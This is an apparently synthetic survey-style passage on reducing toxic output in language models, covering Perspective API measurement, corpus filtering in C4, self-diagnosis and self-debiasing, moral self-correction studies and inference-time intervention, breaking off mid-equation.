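# Detoxification methods that depend on a model's own knowledge of toxic language

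## Where a detoxification method gets its knowledge of toxicity

Detoxification means reducing rude, disrespectful or hateful language in a language model's output. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers call this training on general text pretraining, and they call a model that has had no other training a base model. Most detoxification research works on base models.

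Some methods retrain the base model on cleaner text. Others leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text, so they need a way to tell toxic text from harmless text. Several of the best-known methods use what the base model itself learned from the toxic part of its training text. Developers try to remove that part before training, and if they removed all of it, some of these methods might lack the knowledge they depend on.

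### How a base model comes to write toxic text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit $z_v$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this formulation. Many detoxification methods change the logits directly. Lowering one token's logit by 3 divides its odds relative to any other token by $e^3$, or about 20.

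Researchers seldom sample from the full vocabulary. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. An insult with a probability of 2% can survive that cut and be sampled roughly one time in fifty. The model then continues a text that contains an insult.

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the corpus, and web corpora contain abuse, so nothing discourages a model from learning toxic language. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 were toxic, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, an open imitation of that data. At least 40,000 of the GPT-2 documents had been linked on a single Reddit forum that Reddit later quarantined.

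Language models can produce toxic text even when the prompt is harmless. Given 25 attempts at each harmless sentence opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the openings, and the far larger GPT-3 did so for 50%. Some of the openings that led every model to produce toxic text looked innocent but ended in an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase such as "full of". Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered GPT-2's figure to 23%, while further training on toxic ones raised it to 77%, so the training text does affect the rate.

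Newer base models still produce harmful text from safe openings. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and found that about 10% of safe openings led to a harmful continuation, compared with 76% of toxic openings. The 10% figure is not a rate for everyday use, because their definition of harm covers more than rudeness, including misinformation and advice on self-harm, and because they cut each source text at the point where a harmful ending was most likely.

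### How researchers measure toxicity

Nearly all the toxicity measurements in this field come from the Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make others leave the conversation. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

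Gehman and colleagues built the standard benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, on these scores. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the API's scale, and cut each in half to get a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. Because both metrics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, they can be high even when a model rarely writes toxic text. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2 would reach its 48% toxicity probability on those prompts with only 2.6% of its continuations being toxic.

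The toxic text in RealToxicityPrompts tends to be openly abusive, while the dataset in *ToxiGen* (2022) covers subtler toxicity. It contains more than 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, split between toxic and benign. Annotators mistook 90.5% of the machine-written examples for human writing. Researchers use the dataset to test whether a model can detect toxicity, and as prompts to see what it generates.

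A method could score perfectly on toxicity by producing gibberish, so studies also report perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When perplexity on ordinary text rises after detoxification, the method has damaged the model's fluency.

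### How far to trust the Perspective API

The API's agreement with human readers depends a good deal on the text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents themselves and agreed with it on 88%; on 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement was 80%. On chatbot replies *Why So Toxic?* (2022) reports a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. In other words, nearly half of the replies that the API flagged looked fine to the human annotators, and it missed more than a third of the replies that they found toxic. (The authors still thought it accurate enough for their purpose.)

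In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people rate the output of several detoxified models. Average human ratings fell roughly in step with the Perspective API's scores, so the methods worked and the API can roughly rank them. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification, most were false positives. In one model, which DeepMind had trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once a model's toxicity is low, further reductions in its API score may therefore have little to do with toxicity.

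*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and lists many faults. The API scores text without context and over-flags African American English and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw also retrained it without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone has rescored the texts, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias reran all their baselines. Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers have used the API to filter training text, label examples and then grade the resulting models. This is circular, because a model that inherits the API's mistakes scores well for repeating them.

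The Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These preserve a baseline but cannot be used to score new text. They find no ready replacement for the API. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, and newer "guard" models such as Llama Guard use whatever definition of harm the user writes in the prompt.

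### Four sources of knowledge

A classifier can guide detoxification as well as evaluate it. Welbl and colleagues had their base model generate up to four continuations, scored each with a separate toxicity classifier, and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the one with the lowest score. The share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 44% to 5%. Saglam and Kalogerias's method also uses an outside scorer. It makes small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt and scores the resulting continuations. It then uses those scores to estimate which direction lowers toxicity and moves the vectors that way, usually for fewer than four steps. Both methods use the base model only to generate candidate text, so they would run even if it had no knowledge of toxicity.

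A second language model can replace the classifier. Researchers fine-tune it on toxic text, or on text labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and then use its next-token probabilities to steer the base model away from words that are likely in toxic text. GeDi and DExperts use this approach. The knowledge of toxicity is stored in the second model's weights, separate from the base model's, and much of it comes from examples that the researchers chose.

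The base model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, are a third source. Researchers run labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two apart from the activations alone. Inference-time intervention shifts the activations in the harmless direction as the model generates text. The labels come from outside the model, but the probe can only find a distinction that the model already learned in pretraining.

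Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing rely most on the base model. They describe toxicity in a prompt and use the probabilities the model produces in response. Saglam and Kalogerias compare fourteen detoxification methods by what each requires, and self-debiasing is the only one that needs a hand-written prompt. It needs no retraining, gradients or extra trained component, so any distinctions it can make come from the pretraining corpus.

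### What filtering takes out of a corpus, and what it leaves

The best-documented filtered corpus is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from one month of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that they filtered out offensive language by removing every page that contained any word on a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

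Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the list to see what it had removed. The list had cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, or about 8%, but the removed documents held about 21% of the text. In a sample of 100,000 excluded pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual; other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also misses hateful text that avoids the listed words.

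How much toxic text remains in C4 depends on the definition of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents had an API score of at least 0.5, which would still be around two million documents in a corpus of 365 million. Mendu and colleagues, who used a wider definition and GPT-4o as the judge, found 2.1% of C4 toxic, compared with 4.1% of the unfiltered crawl. In their breakdown, toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% of the raw crawl to 0.5% of C4, while toxic hate and violence made up 0.2% of the raw crawl and 0.3% of C4. C4's filters appear to have removed a lot of pornography without reducing the proportion of hate speech.

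Filtering with a classifier instead of a word list still misses toxic text. The Perspective API caught only 51% of the toxic pages in a set of web pages that Mendu and colleagues had experts label, though some of their categories lie outside what Jigsaw built it to detect. Few developers would want to remove pages that discuss harm without promoting it, such as news reports about extremists or academic work on prejudice. These pages make up 6.8% of C4, double their share of the raw crawl, and a model may well learn something from them about what toxic language is.

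A "clean model", meaning one pretrained on text filtered for toxicity, has always seen some toxic text. Outsiders often cannot tell how much. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blacklists of web addresses. Most developers did not release what others would need to repeat the filtering, and some reports, including those on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy.

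### Three ways to disappoint on a clean model

A method that relies on the base model's own knowledge of toxicity won't work if the model can't tell toxic text from other text. When asked whether a text is toxic, such a model would give "Yes" the same probability for an insult as for a weather report. Self-debiasing compares the model's word probabilities with and without a description of toxicity. If the description makes no difference, the method leaves those probabilities unchanged, so toxicity and perplexity stay the same.

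A model could also represent toxicity but mix it up with other concepts. Suppose toxicity corresponds to a direction $v$ in the model's activations and an unrelated concept to a direction $u$, both of length 1. Pushing the activations a distance $\alpha$ along $v$ also moves them by $\alpha\,(v \cdot u)$ along $u$. This is zero if the two directions are at right angles, but $0.8\alpha$ if $v \cdot u = 0.8$. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on C4 with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They suspect that toxicity is so rare in C4 that, in models trained on C4 alone, its direction overlaps with those of more common concepts, and strong steering could then damage general ability. Toxicity would fall, but perplexity would rise.

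Finally, a clean model may write so little toxic text that even a perfect method has little to correct. The method will then look weak in a results table though it is hardly at fault, especially since most of the remaining high scores may be false alarms. How much there is to correct also depends on the prompt. Welbl and colleagues report that, without a prompt, their model trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. With toxic prompts, the probabilities were 0.87 and 0.88. The two models also differ in size and design.

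## Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing: asking the model what is toxic

If a base model has learned what toxic language looks like, the most direct way to use that knowledge is to ask the model for it. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) proposed two methods that do this. Self-diagnosis asks a model whether a finished text has an undesired attribute. Self-debiasing works while the model is writing, and lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the model is told that the text is toxic. Schick and colleagues tested self-diagnosis first, because a model can't be expected to avoid a behaviour it can't detect.

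### Asking whether a text is toxic

The self-diagnosis prompt puts a text $x$ in quotation marks and adds "Question: Does the above text contain $y$?", followed by "Answer:". Here $y$ describes the attribute. For toxicity it is "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", which Schick and colleagues adapted from the Perspective API's own definition. The method looks only at the probabilities that the model $M$ gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

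$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))}{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y)) + p_M(\text{No} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))}$$

The term $\text{sdg}(x,y)$ stands for the filled-in prompt. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, even though most of the probability went to other words.

Schick and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Google's T5, with 2.8 and 11 billion. They used sentences that GPT-2 had generated for the RealToxicityPrompts study. The API scores six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest API scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and used 2,000 development examples to choose the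 cut-off between a yes and a no.

GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, classified 72.7% of the sentences correctly, averaged over the six attributes. The largest T5 reached 87.3%, but it was judging text by GPT-2, so the name "self-diagnosis" is not quite accurate for T5. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any attribute.

On toxicity alone, GPT2-XL's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the API's. Schick and colleagues point out that this is close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found between the API and human annotators. The comparison probably overstates GPT2-XL's ability, because its test sentences came from the two ends of the API's scale, and leaving out the ambiguous middle raises a correlation. The accuracy figures have the same problem, since they show that a model can tell the worst sentences from the most harmless ones, which is easier than judging a borderline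 remark.

All four GPT-2 models learned from the same corpus, so a shortage of toxic text can't explain why the smallest failed and another succeeded. The smallest model may not have learned the concept of toxicity, or it may have learned it but been unable to answer a question about it. Some evidence supports the second possibility. When Schick and colleagues deleted the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt, accuracy fell sharply for almost all models, although those words carry no information about toxicity. Other small changes, such as asking for "true" or "false", mattered little.

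They also tested a prompt that gave no definition and asked only whether the text contained "toxic language", so the model had to know what "toxic" means. The smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Schick and colleagues concluded that small models do not gain enough understanding of toxicity in pretraining. But when the prompt asked about "offensive, abusive or hateful language" instead, the smaller models did better than with the API's definition. So they had some grasp of offensive language but seem not to have connected it with the word "toxic", which is used here in a rather specialised sense. GPT2-XL did about equally well with every description. Both T5 models did best with the API's wording, which is expected because the API also supplied the labels.

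A low self-diagnosis score on a clean model would therefore be hard to interpret, because the model might not recognise abuse, might not know the name for it, or might be bad at answering questions. A careful tester would try several descriptions and ask the same model an unrelated yes/no question as a control.

Self-diagnosis also cannot improve a text, because it runs only after the text is finished. A program could generate many texts and discard those the model diagnoses as toxic, but this is slow and fails if the model keeps producing toxic text.

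### Lowering the words that a toxic prompt makes likelier

Self-debiasing acts at every token. The program runs the model twice on the text so far, $x$. The first run is ordinary. In the second, a sentence comes before the text: "The following text contains $y$:", with $y$ again the description of the attribute. This second prompt, $\text{sdb}(x,y)$, encourages the model to be toxic. For every word $w$, the program then subtracts one probability from the other:

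$$\Delta(w,x,y) = p_M(w \mid x) - p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x,y))$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the toxic description made the word likelier, and the method treats the word as undesirable. It multiplies the word's ordinary probability by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{p}_M(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta) \cdot p_M(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \geq 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

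The symbol $\propto$ means that the program rescales the results so they again add up to 1. The decay constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalizes a word. Schick and colleagues did not set the probability of suspect words to zero because doing so to even one harmless word by mistake would make perplexity infinite. For the same reason, they kept $\alpha$ at 0.01 or above in their experiments.

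Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and an insult has a probability of 0.20 in the ordinary run and 0.50 under the toxic prompt. Then $\Delta$ is −0.30, $\alpha$ is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the insult's probability drops from 0.20 to about 0.01. In another model, the toxic prompt might raise the same insult's probability only from 0.020 to 0.021. Then $\Delta$ is −0.001, $\alpha$ is about 0.99, and the probability drops only to 0.0198. The table adds a third case and a higher $\lambda$. Its probabilities are from before rescaling, but rescaling changes them little.

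| Case | Ordinary run | Toxic prompt | Result, λ = 10 | Result, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reacts strongly | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Model barely reacts | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| Insult is rare but rises tenfold | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

The second case is what we would expect if the model had not learned what the description refers to. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 hardly helps, because there is almost no difference to amplify.

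In the third case, the insult is ten times as likely under the toxic prompt, so the model clearly associates it with the description. Yet with $\lambda$ at 10, the method removes only about 9% of the word's probability. The formula uses the difference between the two probabilities rather than their ratio, so it has little effect on words that were already unlikely. Clean models probably give most insults a low probability, so self-debiasing could change their output very little even if they recognized toxicity perfectly.

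Schick and colleagues give several reasons for prompting the model for toxic text instead of telling it that the text contains no threats. Language models of the time often misunderstood negation. The indirect method also extends easily to several attributes, because the program can run one toxic prompt for each and use the most negative $\Delta$. But their main reason is that an instruction to avoid something changes the whole text. If a writer announces that the following text is not racist, a reader expects something that touches on race and would be surprised by a remark about the weather. A language model's predictions shift in the same way. Self-debiasing, by contrast, leaves the relative probabilities of all words with $\Delta \geq 0$ unchanged.

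Self-debiasing therefore requires more of a model than self-diagnosis does. In self-diagnosis, a model can answer "Yes" correctly if it has learned to recognise abuse. For self-debiasing to work, the description must also make the model more likely to write abuse, and specifically to use the words it would otherwise have used in this text.

### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing with GPT2-XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to write highly toxic text. The model wrote 20 tokens after each prompt, and the method targeted all six attributes at once. The figures are the share of continuations with an API score of at least 0.5, so they are not comparable with the toxicity probabilities that other studies compute from the worst of 25 continuations. They measured perplexity on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

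| Method | Toxicity | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Banned-word list | 44.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Banned-word list and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 22.2% | – |
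| Further training on non-toxic text | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Further training and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

With $\lambda$ at 10, the average attribute probability fell by about a quarter and perplexity barely rose. With $\lambda$ at 100, the probability fell by more than half and perplexity rose by 22%. Keywords such as "rude" and "racist" worked less well than full descriptions, which suggests that GPT2-XL used more of each description than its most striking word.

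When a banned-word list stopped GPT2-XL from writing any of 403 words, self-debiasing still cut the remaining problems by 19%, so the model was drawing on more than a vocabulary of swear words. Self-debiasing also worked nearly as well after further training on non-toxic text (a 24% cut) as before it (27%). That training was only three passes over 10,000 harmless documents, which is tiny compared with pretraining. It made the model less toxic but evidently left most of the knowledge that self-debiasing needs. A model cleaned up after pretraining is therefore a poor stand-in for one that never read the toxic text.

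Human readers confirmed the direction of these results. For 100 of the prompts, three crowdworkers rated each continuation without knowing the API's scores. They found toxicity in 39.0% of GPT2-XL's ordinary continuations and in 19.7% of those generated with self-debiasing at $\lambda = 100$. Averaged over the six attributes, the rate fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. The API's rate for each attribute was about twice the readers' rate, both with and without self-debiasing. Readers judged 87.0% of the self-debiased continuations fluent, compared with 83.3% of the ordinary ones, and coherence also rose slightly, even though perplexity had increased.

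At the strongest setting, the API still flagged an attribute in almost 18% of its judgements, and Schick and colleagues warn against using self-debiasing as the only safeguard. The method often lowers the probability of harmless words. It has to assess each word from the text before it, when it is not yet clear how the sentence will end. Each extra attribute requires another run of the model at every token, and the results depend on how well the model understands the wording of the attribute descriptions. The study covered only English and used untrained crowdworkers, who brought their own views of what counts as offensive.

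In one of their examples, the prompt is a police report that quotes the start of a threat. GPT2-XL continued with three death threats, and the self-debiased version with $\lambda$ at 10 wrote exactly the same words. A plausible reason is that the threat was already close to certain. If its next word rises from 0.95 to 0.97 under the toxic prompt, $\alpha$ is 0.82, and the word still has a probability of 0.94 after rescaling. Self-debiasing is weak when toxic words are nearly certain, as well as when they are very unlikely.

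### RoBERTa, BERT and exposure to biased text

These results show that GPT2-XL had learned something about toxicity, but not that it needed a lot of toxic text to do so. Schick and colleagues came closest to addressing that question in a second experiment, on social stereotypes.

The bias experiment used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in a few words. One sentence expresses a stereotype, for instance that people who live in trailers are alcoholics, and the other makes the same claim about people who live in mansions. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no overall preference. The models were Google's BERT, in two sizes, and the large version of Facebook's RoBERTa. Both were trained to fill in missing words using the text on either side. $\lambda$ was set to 50, and the prompt described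 the text that followed as discriminating against people because of their race, gender or another characteristic.

RoBERTa started with the worst score and improved the most, by 6.7 points, from 65.5% to 58.8%. BERT-base improved by 3.7 points and BERT-large by 3.3. BERT was trained only on Wikipedia and a collection of books, while RoBERTa was also trained on OpenWebText, which contains far more biased writing. Schick and colleagues hypothesised that RoBERTa improved more "precisely because it was exposed to much more biased data during training", which would help it to recognise bias.

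This is the original statement of the dependence claim, and the evidence for it is thin. RoBERTa started further from the ideal score of 50%, so it had more room to improve. Self-debiasing removed 43% of its excess over 50%, compared with 35% for BERT-base and 34% for BERT-large, a much smaller gap than the raw drops of 6.7 and 3.3 points suggest. RoBERTa was also trained on more text of every kind, so its advantage could come from better language understanding in general. The gains were also uneven. RoBERTa's score on race fell from 64.2% to 52.3%, but all three models got worse on sexual orientation. Both sentences of a pair in that category are often offensive, so a prompt announcing discrimination makes both more likely.

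*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested self-debiasing independently and did not find the same pattern. It compared self-debiasing with four other methods on models that included the base sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. It also added a second benchmark, StereoSet, which measures whether a model rates a stereotyped word as more likely than an anti-stereotyped one in the same sentence. The table shows the drop in each stereotype score, in points, after self-debiasing.

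| Benchmark and type of bias | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 4.96 | 3.06 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 5.63 | 1.17 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 6.67 | 8.57 |
| StereoSet, gender | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| StereoSet, race | 2.73 | 2.89 |
| StereoSet, religion | 2.44 | 1.44 |

RoBERTa gained more in three rows and BERT in the other three. Some of the differences are also tiny. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 sentence pairs about religion, so RoBERTa's lead there amounts to two pairs. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing many conclusions from either benchmark, and note that a model choosing at random would get 50%, a perfect score. They rated self-debiasing the strongest of the five methods overall, but their survey gives no reason to think that it works better on models trained on worse text.

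Even if RoBERTa had clearly done better, the evidence would have been indirect, because stereotypes are not the same as toxicity. A polite sentence can express a stereotype, and a model can learn plenty of stereotypes from Wikipedia and novels.

### T5 learned to recognise toxicity from filtered text

Stronger evidence from the self-diagnosis results suggests instead that recognizing toxicity does not depend on a high proportion of toxic training text. If it did, GPT-2 should have had the advantage, but the best self-diagnoser was T5, which was trained on the filtered corpus C4.

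Before releasing the original T5, Google also trained it on many labelled tasks, which could have taught it to answer questions. Schick and colleagues used version 1.1 to avoid this. According to Google's model card, that version was pretrained only on C4, with no supervised training. The largest T5 therefore reached 87.3% after learning only from filtered web text.

T5 even recognized profanity and sexually explicit language, the two attributes that C4's word list had targeted. If chance is about 50% and T5 had been guessing on both, its average could not have exceeded 83%, even with perfect scores on the other four attributes.

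But T5 is not directly comparable with GPT-2 either. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT2-XL, and accuracy rose steeply with size within each family. T5 can also read a passage in both directions, which may help it answer a question about a whole text.

C4, the filtered corpus used to train T5, also contains more toxic text than its reputation suggests. GPT-2's training data had roughly eight million documents, so at Gehman and colleagues' rate about 340,000 of them were toxic. C4 has about two million toxic documents, or six times as many by this rough count. They are probably shorter than GPT-2's. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the typical C4 document has 227 tokens and the typical OpenWebText document has 634. After adjusting for length, C4 still has about twice as much toxic text. Filtering lowers the proportion of toxic text, but a very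 large corpus can still contain a lot of it.

The T5 result therefore refutes the simple version of the dependence claim, that a model needs a corpus with a high share of toxic text before it can recognise toxicity. It doesn't show what would happen with no toxic text at all. It also doesn't show that self-debiasing still works when the training data is filtered, because Schick and colleagues measured self-debiasing on RealToxicityPrompts only for GPT2-XL and printed just a few sample continuations for T5. A proper test would hold the model's size and design fixed and change only the amount of toxic text. Li and colleagues' pretraining experiment with text from 4chan, which included prompting among its detoxification methods, comes much closer to that.

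### Models that correct themselves when instructed

Today's chat models can follow a plain request to avoid harmful language, so there is no need to compare two sets of probabilities. Inspired by Schick and colleagues, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. Their models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

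One of their tests was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The description doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. When the researchers added a sentence asking the largest model to avoid bias and stereotypes, its bias score fell by about 43%. When they also had it write out how to avoid bias before answering, the score fell by about 84%.

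Ganguli and colleagues report that this ability appears at 22 billion parameters. On BBQ, that threshold is partly an artefact, because the smaller models had bias scores near zero without any instruction and so had little to correct. Another of their tests is more convincing. They measured how closely a model's choice of "he" or "she" for an occupation followed real employment statistics. The correlation was about 0.6 at every size, and only models with at least 22 billion parameters reduced it on request. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models can do it too, and later papers by the same group describe success with 3.8 billion parameters after safety training.

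In 2021 Zhao and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large written instructions to avoid stereotypes, and its answers did not become less biased. Schick and colleagues gained 6.7 points on the same kind of model by self-debiasing. The benchmarks differ, and Zhao and colleagues had first trained their model to answer questions. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can have usable knowledge of bias without being able to act on a request to avoid it. A failed instruction, like a failed self-diagnosis, may therefore be weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining.

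Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for their self-correcting models, and they assume that the models learned the concept from their training text. They expect that text to include people expressing stereotypes and, perhaps less often, people identifying and correcting them. A filter aimed at abuse could leave the corrections in. They did not vary the training data, so they could not tell which kind of text mattered. Human feedback is another possible source of this knowledge, and more of it generally made the models less biased on BBQ.

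### Does self-correction rest on recognition?

A model might follow an instruction to be harmless without being able to tell harmful text from harmless text. If so, successful self-correction would be poor evidence that it knows what toxicity is. Several studies have examined this possibility since 2024, mostly from one group at Michigan State University and elsewhere.

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) examined models' internal activations and proposed that self-correction is superficial, because it improves the output but does little to reduce what the study calls immorality in the activations. Instructions helped most when the model already ranked the correct answer first. In those cases, the instruction may mostly reinforce a choice the model would have made anyway.

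Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested recognition more directly in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, using RealToxicityPrompts. Over several rounds, they asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to make their continuations less toxic. For Mistral-7B, the average toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043, and to 0.022 when a second model supplied feedback. They then showed each model two of its own continuations from the same series and asked which was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than they had successfully detoxified their text. The researchers took this to suggest that the models could correct toxicity without recognising it.

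That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The two continuations came from random rounds of one series, and with average scores around 0.05, many pairs must have been almost equally harmless. Such pairs are hard to rank, and the API's own ranking of them may be noise, so a model could fail this test and still recognise an insult.

In a follow-up, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared self-correction and self-diagnosis on BBQ. They took only the questions where a model had successfully corrected itself and asked it whether a given social group was being stereotyped. The model answered correctly in 66.6% of the cases about gender, 64.9% of those about age and 63.2% of those about nationality, which is not far above guessing for a yes/no question. When they trained two small Llama models to correct themselves better,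 the models became worse at diagnosis in five of ten tests. Including sentences in the training texts that stated outright that a stereotype was present did not help with self-correction, and in nine of ten tests the best results came from texts without them.

BBQ makes this separation easy, though. When a question leaves out the necessary information, the right answer is always some version of "can't be determined", so a model asked to avoid stereotypes can pick that option every time without noticing any stereotype. Open-ended writing has no such option, although a model could write bland text instead.

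*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated instructions activate moral concepts in the model and reduce its uncertainty, and that performance settles after about six rounds on average. This is compatible with the studies that call self-correction superficial, since a model can have a concept available and still not use it to check its own text.

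A model can also keep its ability to recognise harm after losing much of its ability to produce it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that removing a small set of weights from safety-trained models sharply reduced harmful answers but left the models largely able to detect and explain harm. If these abilities are also separable in base models, self-diagnosis could work on a clean model even if self-debiasing does not. The model might have read enough discussion of abuse to answer "Yes" when asked whether an insult is toxic, but too little actual abuse to write an insult when given a toxic prompt.

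## Inference-time intervention: steering along a toxicity direction inside the model

Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing work through a model's output, so they can miss anything the model has learned but can't express in an answer. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations instead. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a kind of activation steering that changes the activations of only a few dozen attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful, and other researchers have since used it to reduce toxicity.

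An attention head is a small part of a language model that gathers information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head adds its result to the residual stream, a vector that passes through all the layers. The model computes its logits from this vector after the last layer. LLaMA-7B, the model Li and colleagues used most, has 1,024 heads. ITI has to read and change head outputs, so it doesn't work on a model available only through a company's API.

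### From labelled texts to a steering vector

To use ITI against toxicity, researchers start with texts that people have labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They run each text through the model and record each attention head's output at the last token, which in LLaMA-7B is a vector of 128 numbers.

They then train a separate probe for each head. A probe has a weight vector $\theta$, and for a text that produces the head output $x$ it estimates

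$$p(\text{non-toxic} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

Li and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest. If a probe is right only half the time on a balanced test set, a linear classifier can't detect the concept in that head. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the top $K$.

The intervention pushes the output of each of these heads in a chosen direction. One option is the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The other is the difference of means, the vector from the head's average output on toxic texts to its average output on non-toxic texts. The researchers scale the direction to length 1 and measure $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, so that they can use one strength setting for heads with large and small outputs.

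While the model generates text, the program adds the direction to the output of each selected head at every token:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,d_h)$$

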